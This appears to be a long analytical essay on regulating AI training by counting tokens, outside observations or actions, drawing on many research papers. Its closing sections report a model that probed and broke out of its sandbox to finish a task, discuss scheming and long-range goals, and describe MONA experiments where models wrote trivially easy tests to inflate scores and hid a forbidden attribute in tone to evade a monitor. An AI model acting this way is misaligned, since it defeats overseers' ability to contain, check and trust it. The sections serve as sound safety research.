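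$$r_t = \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t).$$

Reaching the final answer counts as reaching all the intermediate results, so the model doesn't lose reward by finding a different route.

The researchers also used the method on mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 attempts with 8,000 tokens each. They trained one copy of the model with a limit of 4,000 tokens and another with 8,000, then tested both with 16,000. The 4,000-token copy did better. Fu and colleagues suspect that the 8,000-token copy had learned to guess early to finish in time. The 4,000-token copy could not finish during training, so it earned all its reward from intermediate results.

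A cap on response length therefore doesn't limit the length of the tasks a model can learn from, since a developer can train the model on the opening part of a solution too long for the cap. But this requires a reference solution and another model to judge progress. The researchers leave longer agentic tasks, such as software work, to future studies.

### Reasoning without written tokens

Some reasoning produces no text, so a token count would miss it completely, although the computation would still take up chip time. A language model normally turns its internal state into a token after each pass through its layers. Coconut, a 2024 method, instead feeds that state back in as the next input, and its training gradually replaces the written chain of thought with these states. Other models run the same layers several times before they write anything. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained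 Language Model* (2026) adds this repetition to a model already trained to predict text. It reports a limit on extrapolation that depends on what the training covered, and it cites other recent work on the risk that too many repetitions make predictions worse.

### Whether to add linked pieces together

Anyone drafting a length threshold has to decide whether to add up the pieces of a chain. For example, a threshold of 32,000 tokens could be applied to three episodes. In the first, a model solves a mathematics problem in one response of 98,304 tokens. In the second, it writes the same number of tokens in 23 Delethink chunks. In the third, a hypothetical software agent takes 23 turns. At each turn, it reads a 1,000-token summary of its work so far and 3,000 tokens of tool output, then writes a total of 4,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and an updated summary.

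| Episode | Longest piece | Total written | Pieces counted separately | Pieces added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one response | 98,304 | 98,304 | false alarm | false alarm |
| Mathematics, 23 chunks | 8,192 | 98,304 | correct | false alarm |
| Software agent, 23 turns | 8,000 | 92,000 | miss | correct |

An inspector who counts the pieces separately will flag neither the chunked mathematics nor the agent, and one who adds them together will flag both, though only the agent should be flagged. No threshold would flag the agent alone, because the chunked mathematics is slightly longer than the agent's episode on both measures. It is also longer if the inspector adds up everything the model reads and writes at each step, at 188,416 tokens against 184,000. The agent is invented, but its design is realistic, since the household agent of Liang and colleagues also starts each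 turn from a short, fresh prompt.

The choice also affects how much a limit would hinder training. If pieces are added together, splitting the work doesn't make the limit easier to meet. If they count separately, a limit of 8,000 tokens would hinder mathematics training much less than it seemed to when each problem had to fit into one response. Delethink did only slightly worse with chunks of about 4,000 tokens than with 8,000. However, the model had already learned from long responses, as had most of the models in the shortening experiments.

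A rule that adds pieces together also needs a test for which pieces to combine. A shared reward is the test that best fits the concern about planning, because training can reinforce a plan only as far ahead as the reward extends. This test would combine the chunks in Delethink and InftyThink+ but leave the turns in ByteDance's pipeline separate. However, a developer who rewarded each of an agent's turns separately would have only short episodes to report, and the results from Reasoning Cache suggest that rewarding pieces separately can still improve performance over much longer stretches.

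The other obvious test is whether a later piece contains text from an earlier one. That would join the pieces in all four methods, but it is hard to say where the chain should end. Reasoning Cache reuses summaries from earlier passes through the data, so its chains would keep growing throughout training. ByteDance's warm-up training in judging programs used solutions that models had written in earlier training runs, so each short judging episode would also include the response from the earlier run that produced the solution.

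## Counting outside observations instead of tokens

In the chunked mathematics example and the hypothetical software agent example, the model writes about the same amount of text in the same number of pieces. But the software agent also receives 3,000 tokens of tool output at each turn, while the model doing mathematics receives no outside input. A rule could count these outside observations instead of tokens.

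Any limit from zero to five outside observations classifies all eight recipes correctly, while the best token limit makes three errors. The four reasoning recipes allow no outside observations, and the four agentic ones allow roughly 6, 40, 50 and 80. This result is partly circular, since the four reasoning recipes count as reasoning training because they have no tools. Training that mixes reasoning with tool use is a better test.

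### What an environment adds to the formal model

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. It consists of states, the actions available in them, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and a reward. In Zhang's version for reasoning training, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R1*, a software framework for training agents, write out the rule for moving between states:

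$$s_{t+1}=s_t\oplus a_t\quad\text{with probability }1.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "append". Once the model has chosen a token, the next state is always the old text plus that token.

For agentic training, Zhang uses a partially observable process in which the action is the model's whole response at a turn. What happens next also depends on an environment, such as a website or a software project, and the model sees only part of it. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* expresses this with two equations:

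$$s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad o_t=O(s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the full state of the world and $o_t$ is the part the model reads. In software repair, $s_t$ includes every file in the project, while $o_t$ might be the one file the model has just opened.

The two surveys divide reasoning training into steps of different sizes, but this doesn't affect the number of outside observations. A 23,000-token solution contains none under either convention.

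*Landscape* also divides an agent's outputs into text and actions. Text leaves the environment unchanged. An action either obtains new information through a tool, for example by searching for "Einstein", or changes a physical or simulated environment, for example by moving north in a game.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, treat reasoning as a special case of the sequential problem. In both kinds of training, they write, the model maximises

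$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of turns. Setting $T=1$ and $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary training on mathematics or code. If reasoning is just the shortest kind of sequential task, a legal line between the two may seem arbitrary.

A special case can still be easy to recognise. With one turn, there is no later decision for an outside observation to influence. The objection has more force against limits above zero. Nothing in the equations changes abruptly between two turns and 50, so they can't be used to decide whether a regulator should allow five observations or 20. Counting turns is also a poor substitute for counting outside observations, since multi-round reasoning without tools can have many turns and no outside observations.

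### Osogami's limit on consecutive actions

Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, proposes regulating agents by limiting how many actions they may take in a row without a human. Osogami argues that designers can leave out actions that are dangerous by themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon, but can't observe the whole state of the world or list everything that might lead to a catastrophe. Osogami thinks a few harmless actions may still carry little risk when combined, but that nobody can be confident about a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions.

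The limit would rise with experience. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of $T-1$ actions carry very low existential risk, whatever the starting conditions, regulators could allow sequences of $T$. Osogami compares this to accepting a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations because experience with models trained with $10^{24}$ has been good. Developers or deployers would submit three things to a regulator:

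- **An action space.** This describes everything the agent may do autonomously.
- **An autonomy limit.** This is the longest sequence of actions allowed before a human must step in, with an explanation of how the developer counts them.
- **Safety evidence.** This includes test results and records of how the agent behaved with shorter sequences.

Agents that control physical devices would have different limits from agents that mostly produce text or images. An agent that reached its limit could consult a human and continue under careful supervision. Osogami suggests that agents track their own actions and that developers build the limit into the agent's objective, so that the agent either finishes in time or shuts itself down. Legal penalties would have to deter developers from evading the rule.

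Osogami would allow the count to include only designated actions. These could include calls to outside software and interactions with people or machines, while single tokens and internal reasoning steps may be too fine-grained to matter. A 100,000-token proof might then count as one action, the delivery of a document.

When several agents work together, Osogami would combine their actions into a graph and limit its total size. A central controller could track the graph, and agents without a controller would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate without arranging it. The paper also leaves open which actions should count and how to make sure that agents stop at the limit.

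The safety evidence would be hard to obtain. With only 20 possible actions, there are about $10^{13}$ sequences of ten, so developers could test only a tiny sample. Osogami argues only that longer sequences leave more room for dangerous ones, and does not treat length as a direct measure of risk.

The definition of an action is also easy to stretch. *Landscape* allows one action to consist of a series of smaller ones, so a developer could declare "run this script" as a single action even if the script makes hundreds of web requests. Osogami expects developers to define actions so that their agents can do useful work, but a very broad definition would also allow that.

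Osogami's limit applies to agents in use. In training, it would limit the number of actions or outside observations in each episode. The two counts are usually close. For example, the prime-number repair had six tool calls and five outside observations, because the last call submitted the work and ended the episode. Observations are easier to inspect because each one leaves text in the training data, but counting them would miss an action that changes something and returns nothing, such as sending an email.

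### Code and proof checkers

Running code doesn't necessarily produce an outside observation. When DeepSeek and ByteDance trained on programming problems, the tests ran after the response was complete and affected only the reward.

The same is possible in formal mathematics, where the model writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), the model writes a whole proof in one pass. Lean then checks the individual steps as well as the finished proof, and training turns these checks into rewards. The model can't read this detailed feedback and revise the proof within the same episode, so the count of outside observations is zero.

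In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and let it write and run Python code while it reasoned. When the model finishes a block of code, the software pauses the model, runs the code in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and inserts the output or error message into the text. The model then continues reasoning. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one.

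After 400 training steps, the model solved 67.0% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 40.0% after 1,080 steps of text-only training. Its average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 because short programs replaced long calculations. By the end, about 98% of its responses included code. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) also returns code output to the model and uses ReTool for comparison.

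ReTool's training makes responses shorter, so a token limit would encourage it, but a ban on outside observations would prohibit it. ReTool is agentic training under the definition used here, because the model acts and reads the results. However, the model mostly uses its tool as a calculator, which is far from what a ban on autonomous agents is meant to prevent.

One way to permit such tools is to look at where their output comes from. If a sandbox has no data files or internet connection, its output follows almost entirely from the code the model submitted, so the model could in principle have worked it out by hand. But the model could not work out search results or the contents of an unfamiliar software project by reasoning alone.

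A rule could exempt tools whose output depends only on what the model submits. Inspectors would have to examine the sandbox as well as the logs, because a developer could install a simulated company in the sandbox and still call it a code interpreter.

A proof checker that returns errors could qualify for this exemption if its library of known theorems is fixed, but it can be hard to spot in the records. *OProver* (2026) trains a model to write Lean proofs over several rounds. If an attempt fails, the model starts the next round with the theorem, some proofs of similar theorems, the failed attempt and Lean's error messages, but doesn't see any earlier attempts.

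For the part of the training that imitates successful repairs, the software stores every round as a separate example. It split the project's roughly 164,000 proof attempts that needed at least one repair into 280,000 examples. Each example's prompt already contains the error messages, so an inspector who counted only text that arrives after the prompt would find no outside observations.

To catch this, a rule would also have to count prompt text that an outside system produced in response to the model's earlier output. This would include Lean's error messages but not the model's own text carried over between chunks of reasoning.

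### A single search and a simulated world

If the limit on outside observations is zero, a single search makes an episode agentic. A developer could get around the limit by running the search in advance and putting the results in the prompt. The model might then read the same passages, but it would not learn to choose what to search for. It is therefore sensible to treat the two cases differently, although learning to write one good query is only a small step towards autonomy.

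A limit of five or ten observations would permit simple research questions and still catch the household and software agents, which may act 40 times or more. It would catch even the software agent that Wang and Ammanabrolu trained with only 6,000 tokens, because that agent had up to 40 tool calls. But five observations could be five calculator results or five long reports on a company's finances, so the count is only a rough guide to what the model learned from them.

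Developers can also have another model write the environment's responses, so no real website or customer is necessary. That model might play a shop assistant or describe the rooms of a house while the model in training decides what to do. *Landscape* lists user messages among the signals that an agent receives between turns, and a simulated user's messages have the same function. Yang and colleagues, in the survey that treats reasoning as a special case, describe methods that build environments automatically and could eventually let those environments evolve with the model.

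These replies count as outside observations because the model in training didn't write them. The definition is harder to apply when a copy of the same model plays the environment. If the copy has information that the acting model lacks, such as where the apple is hidden, its replies add something new and should count, but ByteDance's judge had no such information.

A model could write both sides of the exchange in one response, including commands and their imagined results. The count of outside observations would be zero, but the model would be practising on its own guesses about the world.

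### What an inspector could find in the records

Agentic training usually leaves a distinctive pattern in the data. The software marks which tokens the model wrote, because only those should affect the update. In simplified notation, the quantity that Cheng and colleagues minimise in training is

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_k m_k A_k\log p_k,$$

where $k$ runs over all the tokens in an episode, $A_k$ is the advantage of token $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives it. The mask $m_k$ is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for everything else.

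In a single-response episode, the mask is a block of zeros for the prompt followed by a block of ones. Each outside observation adds another block of zeros:

- Reasoning: 0000 11111111
- One tool result: 0000 111 000 11111

An inspector can therefore count outside observations by counting how many times the mask changes from 0 to 1 and subtracting one. The prime-number repair has six turns, so the mask changes from 0 to 1 six times and the count is five. A program can do this for millions of episodes without anyone reading them.

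A count based on the mask can be too high or too low. Khatri and colleagues inserted a fixed sentence when the model's reasoning time was up. If their software masked that sentence, the count would be one, although the sentence reveals nothing about the problem or the world. OProver would have a count of zero because it stores its rounds separately. A developer could also hide tool use by leaving tool output unmasked, but this might harm the training. Feng and colleagues mask the interpreter's output to keep training stable and the model's reasoning coherent.

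How easy the records are to inspect depends on their format. Cheng and colleagues describe three:

| Format | What an inspector can see | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | who wrote each piece of text | may not reproduce the exact tokens used in training |
| One long token sequence | the exact tokens | doesn't mark where each turn starts and ends |
| Step-by-step records | each observation, action, reply and reward | requires software that stores them |

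Agent-R1 uses step-by-step records. It can summarise or remove earlier text in the model's next input while keeping the full history for training. A rule requiring this format would solve the problem of OProver's separate rounds if the records also linked the steps of each episode.

### Why re-running the training is hard

A developer could falsify any of these records, so inspectors may want to repeat part of the training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests taking two neighbouring checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and repeating the steps between them. Matching results support the developer's account of the data and code. Inspectors could also require a verifiably random order for the training data to make forgery harder.

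Developers cannot shuffle data in advance if the data are generated during the training run, as in reinforcement learning, where the current model generates the responses it learns from. Baker and colleagues suggest checking instead that the developer did not generate the data in a way that would help a forgery, which is a less straightforward test.

Repeating an update on stored data is the easier part. *OPEN-1B* (2026), from Gensyn, describes a model that lets anyone replay any single step of its initial text-prediction training on one ordinary machine. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the same sum can differ slightly across hardware. Gensyn prevented this by fixing the order of the operations. If a developer did the same and stored all episodes, inspectors might also be able to replay reinforcement learning updates.

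They would still need to know that the episodes were genuine. Zhang points out that feeding recorded text back into a model doesn't restore the exact internal state it had while writing. Even restoring that state would not bring back the outside environment, because a website may have changed since the training run or a search engine may rank its results differently.

This difficulty could help an inspector. If a developer declares that an episode had no outside observations, the inspector should be able to regenerate all of it from the prompt, the saved model and the random settings. Baker and colleagues propose similar checks for models in use, and think that hardware randomness can be controlled there with little overhead. An agentic episode would come out differently without its environment, so a claim of zero observations is easier to test than a claim of at most 20.

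The check would be expensive, because the model changes at every training step and the developer would have to keep many copies of it. It would also be necessary to sample enough episodes. If a share $p$ of the episodes is agentic, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ random samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 4% of episodes are agentic, as in the earlier example that neither the average nor the 95th percentile detected, an inspector who samples 100 episodes has a 98% chance of finding at least one agentic episode. But in a run as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, 5,000 agentic episodes are only about 0.09% of the total, and the inspector would need roughly 3,200 samples for a 95% chance of finding one.

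### Mathematics with agents and proof checkers

A limit on outside observations would restrict mathematics even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly. In September 2026, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on it at the same time. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. They found the proof after about 88 hours. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17.

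The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. The average message was as long as a long competition solution, so the work combined very long reasoning with very many interactions. If each message counted as an action in Osogami's graph, the total would be in the millions, where Osogami says nobody can be confident of safety.

Other major results of 2026 also relied on agents or proof checkers. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no human-readable paper, and that the Lean community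 certified the proof the next day.

These are uses of finished models, so a rule about training would affect them only if the models needed practice with outside observations. ReTool gives some evidence that they do. After learning from worked examples how to use the code interpreter, its model solved 40.9% of the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning with the interpreter raised this to 67.0%. *OProver* similarly argues that a model trained only on finished proofs first encounters error messages when people use it.

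On the other hand, ByteDance got most of the benefit of its multi-round pipeline from a model trained only on single responses. Text-only models have also overtaken ReTool on the AIME. Torres reports that most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt, which suggests that very large teams of agents are often unnecessary. But one prompt can start a long session with tools, so this doesn't show that the model worked without outside observations.

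An exemption for isolated code interpreters and proof checkers would cover training like ReTool's and most of OProver's, but not practice with the stored internet pages that the Navier–Stokes agents could read. It also would not cover many systems that use general software agents to write proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes one, Numina-Lean-Agent, in which a general coding agent directs the work and uses Lean, a theorem search and other tools. Training such an agent to handle software projects may improve its mathematics, but it also develops the abilities that a ban on agents would target.

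### Four rules on the same cases

Two further rules are meant to avoid the weaknesses of plain token and observation counts. One counts only the tokens that follow the first outside observation, so it allows unlimited reasoning without tools and also allows brief tool use. But the result depends on when the model uses the tool. With a threshold of 20,000 tokens, a model that looks up a definition and then reasons for 30,000 tokens would exceed the limit, but it would not if it did the same reasoning before looking up the definition.

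The other rule applies the shared-reward test for linked pieces of reasoning to every kind of training. It flags any run that gives one turn credit for a reward earned at a later turn. This includes ReTool, because a correct final answer also reinforces the code the model wrote earlier.

OProver does not, because it rewards each round only for its own proof. Suppose two attempts at a theorem take two rounds each, and only the second round of one attempt succeeds. The failed round that led to the successful repair gets the same negative advantage as the other two failures. The model learns to respond to errors, but not to make a useful mistake on purpose. A developer could escape the rule by rewarding an agent's turns separately too.

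The table applies the four rules to the hard cases. It uses the developers' maximum lengths and sets both token thresholds at 20,000, a number that happens to suit these examples. The one-search and simulated-world cases assume a single reward at the end. Counting any outside observation is the only rule that catches all five agentic cases and permits both kinds of long reasoning, but it treats a calculator the same as a simulated household.

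| Training case | More than 20,000 tokens | Any outside observation | More than 20,000 tokens after the first observation | Reward carried across turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | | | | |
| One 100,000-token response, code run only for the score | flagged | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| 98,304 tokens in linked chunks with a shared reward | flagged | permitted | permitted | flagged |
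| **Agentic** | | | | |
| ReTool, code results returned, up to 16,384 tokens | permitted | flagged | permitted | flagged |
| OProver, proof errors returned | depends on length | flagged if the records link the rounds | depends on length | permitted |
| One search and a short answer, up to 4,096 tokens | permitted | flagged | permitted | flagged |
| Household simulated by another model, 25,600 tokens | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged |
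| Software agent with 40 tool calls and 6,000 tokens | permitted | flagged | permitted | depends on the reward |

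## Whether long reasoning training itself produces agents

Calling a flagged mathematics run a false alarm assumes that reasoning training doesn't create what a ban on agents is meant to prevent. This assumption could be wrong because reasoning training might give a model the ability to carry out long tasks in the world, or might give it long-term goals. Experiments on software repair suggest that single-response training makes a model much easier to turn into an agent, but doesn't make it one. There are fewer experiments on goals, and the main arguments about them depend on how far ahead the reward reaches, which a token count doesn't measure.

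### Turning a single-response model into an agent

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on single responses helps a model that later works as an agent. The team, led from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained a 72-billion-parameter model to repair software through a fixed pipeline, in which the model never chooses the next step. The model first names the files that probably contain the bug. The pipeline then copies those files into a new prompt, and the model writes a repair in one response. In a separate role, the model writes a test that should fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code.

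The training had three stages:

1. The model learned to predict about 150 billion tokens of text, including bug reports and code changes from GitHub.
2. It imitated long reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written in both roles.
3. It practised writing repairs and tests with reinforcement learning, with ten responses per problem and a limit of 64,000 tokens including the prompt. Each response earned 1 or 0, depending on what happened when the software ran the code.

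As in mathematics, responses grew longer during the reinforcement learning while the success rate rose.

The researchers then trained the model to imitate 5,016 recorded runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed bugs with tools, but did no reinforcement learning on tool use. The resulting agent could take up to 100 turns and solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 repair problems, on the first attempt.

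Yang, Wang and colleagues gave the same agent training to the original model and to copies saved after each stage of the earlier training, to see what that earlier training had contributed. The original model reached its best score with all 5,016 runs. The copy from the end of the third stage matched that score after only 100 runs, or about 8.4 million tokens instead of 403 million. The original model gained little from more than about 50 turns, while the fully trained copy kept solving more problems beyond 70. The researchers suspect that habits of reflection learned in long responses carry over to long series of turns.

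The counts suggest a simpler explanation for most of the improvement, which is that the single-response training mainly improved the reasoning an agent does between observations. Over three runs on the 500 problems, the agent built from the original model had a correct repair in 484 cases when it finished its first attempt, before it had tested that repair. The agent built from the fully trained model had one in 605 cases. Further work added 94 successes for the original model and 113 for the trained one. So 121 of the 140 extra successes came from better first repairs, and only 19 came from what the agent did afterwards.

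Reinforcement learning may also contribute only a small part of the models' ability to act as agents. After training to imitate 200 agent runs, the copy from the end of the first stage did about as well as the later copies. About half of that stage's training data came from 20 billion tokens of synthetic text, which included examples of reasoning and agent-like interaction and which the developers repeated four times. When the researchers tested the models as agents without any further agent training, the copy from the end of reinforcement learning did worse than the one from just before it. They suspect it had adapted too closely to the pipeline's format.

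Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) found broad transfer from even narrower training in *SWE-RL*, a study led from Meta. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write code repairs in single responses, with a context limit of 16,000 tokens. The reward was the textual similarity between the model's repair and a human developer's, so training didn't involve running the code. In a fixed pipeline that generated 500 candidate repairs per problem, the model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified. It could also find faulty files and write tests, which it hadn't practised in this training, and it improved on five other kinds of task, including mathematics and general language understanding. A version trained by imitation instead got worse on those five on average. But the pipeline decided every next step, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do as an agent.

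### Abilities that don't carry over

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but changed the outside world only twice, by renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. The paper calls a task long-horizon when success depends on keeping track of the situation, maintaining dependencies or recovering from errors across repeated interactions. A long algebraic solution exercises some of these skills, since the model has to remember intermediate results and abandon approaches that fail. However, the model can discard a wrong line of algebra, so it doesn't have to deal with mistakes it can't undo, such as a message sent to the wrong person.

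Models trained on mathematics also do poorly on many everyday tasks. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models on about 7,500 ordinary user requests, with a separate model scoring the answers, and compared them with several mathematics models of similar size. The mathematics models scored 10 to 25 points lower on average on tests of conversation and creative writing. Yin and colleagues similarly found in their controlled comparison that training on open-ended requests greatly improved reasoning and coding, while training on checkable problems improved conversation much less.

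Long reasoning can still help outside mathematics. The better models in Bhaskar, Ye and Chen's comparison also reasoned at length before answering, and they beat versions with the same training but no written reasoning. The best of them averaged 48.9 across seven tests, against 45.1 for the version without reasoning. The narrowness therefore seems to come from the training problems and the reward. The tests covered tasks such as answering users' questions and writing stories, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. Automatic judges also scored many of the answers, which favoured models trained to please such a judge.

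Evidence from agent tasks suggests that agents learn or achieve something by interacting that they don't by reasoning longer. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which giving agents more interaction steps worked better than giving them more reasoning tokens per step, with the same amount of computation. The Kimi-Dev results also suggest this. Working as an agent, the model solved 74.0% of the problems with ten attempts at each, about as many as it solved with 30 attempts in the pipeline.

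### When only the number of steps changes

In most comparisons between short and long tasks, the long ones are also harder in other ways. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, avoided this by building tasks that had the same decision rules, required the same kind of reasoning, and differed only in the number of actions needed to finish. Increasing the number of actions was enough to make training severely unstable. They attribute this instability to the fact that the model rarely completes a long task by chance, and to the difficulty of telling which actions contributed to the result.

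The first problem is the same one that made long series of arithmetic puzzles hard to learn. If a model gets each action right 90% of the time, about 92% of groups of 16 attempts at a 50-action task contain no success, so with a pass-or-fail reward the model learns nothing from them. *h1* (2025), which presents a method for training models to reason over longer chains of problems, proves a similar result. It shows that, in a simplified setting, training directly on the longest chains takes exponentially more samples as they get longer, and that starting with short chains avoids this.

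Kim and colleagues found that reducing the number of steps stabilised training and improved performance on long tasks. Models trained this way also generalised better to longer versions of the tasks. This undermines the premise that long-range planning, or at least the ability to do it, comes from training over long episodes. A threshold on episode length might even push developers towards a better way to train agents.

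The result may not extend to tasks where later steps require something new. In the controlled tasks, a model that has learned the decision rule only has to keep applying it, but real projects become more complicated as files and unfinished work pile up. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters imitated correct solutions to four-step tasks until it completed all of them. It then completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step ones. On steps after the fourth, even when all the earlier steps were correct, it chose the right action 68.8% of the time in the eight-step tasks and 50.4% in the 16-step tasks. If errors were independent, it would get all four later steps right about 22% of the time, close to the observed 25%, and all 12 right less than 0.1% of the time. The model was small and learned by imitation,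 and reinforcement learning might transfer better.

The length of training examples can also change how long an agent keeps trying. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents that learned to use a command line from recorded runs with maximum lengths from 4K to 16K. The 4K agent gave up too early. The 16K agent was the best at recovering from setbacks, but it kept working on problems it had already solved and sometimes broke a correct solution. On one text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 steps, while the 16K agent succeeded in three and averaged 23.

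### A persistent model inside OpenAI

Persistence is an ability that also affects what a model does when someone blocks it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access.

In one case, the model's sandbox blocked the outside access it needed to submit a code change on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and submitted the change. OpenAI reports that earlier models were less persistent and gave up on this part of the task. The company argues that monitoring single actions is no longer enough, because models may act on their own for "hours, days, or even weeks" and their intent may show only in the whole sequence of actions.

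The model could have broken out of the sandbox even if it cared only about finishing its submission. The incident is therefore a reason to worry about long-running agents even if their goals are short-term. But OpenAI had trained this model for long-running work, so it is weak evidence about models trained only to solve mathematics problems in one response.

### Goals that reach past the episode

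The worry about goals is that a model might come to want something far in the future and behave well during training only to protect its chance of getting it. Joe Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023). This kind of scheming requires a goal that extends beyond the training episode.

An episode's length depends on which consequences affect training. Carlsmith distinguishes an "intuitive episode", which is whatever unit a developer chooses to call an episode, from an "incentivized episode", which is the period over which training punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of an action. In a six-month training run, no update can depend on what happens after the run ends, so the incentivized episode is at most six months long and can be much shorter.

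The two kinds of episode don't always match. Suppose an agent can either take one point for itself each day or give ten points to the next day's agent, and the developer calls each day an episode. Basic policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, learn to take the point. But Carlsmith cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which another algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes learned to give the ten points away, even though it was configured to ignore future episodes. An inspector therefore can't rely on the episode boundaries in the developer's code to know how far ahead training encourages a model to look.

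Carlsmith then asks whether longer episodes make long-range goals more likely. Training a model on month-long episodes still puts no direct pressure on it to care about the following year, and punishes it if it sacrifices reward within the month for something later. But Carlsmith thinks the risk rises somewhat, because the model gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them. Carlsmith also reports a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about a month is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes.

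Even a model with no goals beyond the month could be dangerous. If it pursues reward, it has an incentive to help seize control of the reward process whenever doing so would increase its reward before the month ends.

Training on short episodes can also produce long-range goals. A developer who wants a model to maximize profit over several years can't wait years for each reward, so they might instead reward short-term behavior that looks likely to lead to profit later. The model could learn to please the evaluator instead, but if the method works, it ends up with a goal that extends far past its episodes. Carlsmith thinks this may be riskier than it looks, because an evaluator who only predicts the consequences may not notice that a profitable plan also does a lot of harm.

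On this argument, ordinary mathematics training looks fairly safe, because the reward depends on whether the final answer is right and not on anything that happens afterwards. A 100,000-token solution gives the model no more incentive to influence what happens next year than a 500-token one. By contrast, a developer could ask for a one-page business strategy and base the reward on how well a judge expects the company to be doing in three years. That episode would pass every token limit considered so far and contain no outside observations, but it is much closer to the case that worries Carlsmith.

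### Rohin Shah's argument from training length

Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, sees episode length as a reason for optimism. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shah agreed that developers could easily train a model to be deceptive by accident. But Shah expected reinforcement learning to run over "a week or a month at most", not a year. Shah's default prediction is that the model learns to get whatever reward it can within that period, whereas a plan to take over the world needs a goal with a much longer horizon.

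The interview took place in December 2025 and came out in June 2026. In the accompanying summary, the host, Robert Wiblin, gives the figure as "a week at most" and presents it as describing current training. In the transcript, Shah makes a looser forecast that allows for a month. OpenAI's mention of models acting for weeks doesn't contradict either version, because it refers to how long models may run and doesn't specify the length of their training episodes.

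Shah accepts that deception learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones, and claims only that nobody should expect this by default. Carlsmith also thinks that training on a limited period can produce a goal with no time limit. They differ mostly in emphasis, and neither offers an experiment showing how likely such generalisation is. Their arguments have the same implication for reasoning training. A model needs about half an hour to write a 100,000-token solution, and a week is about 300 times as long, so if Shah is right about week-long episodes, his argument applies even more strongly to single responses.

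### MONA

Google DeepMind researchers, Shah among them, have tested what happens when training rewards a model only for its current step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a series of actions that its developers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards too, as in the alternative that ByteDance's team described but didn't use. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", credits action $i$ only with

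$$r^I_i+r^A_i.$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn to take actions with long-term benefits, but only when the overseer can foresee those benefits. The overseer must not base the judgment on what happens afterwards, since that would again reward the model for plans the overseer doesn't understand.

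The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- **Writing tests and code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so it scored well even though its code often failed on better tests. With MONA, its measured score was lower but its code was better.
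- **Deciding on loans.** The same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it from the rewritten version alone. The researchers made nationality a perfect guide to the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to performance.
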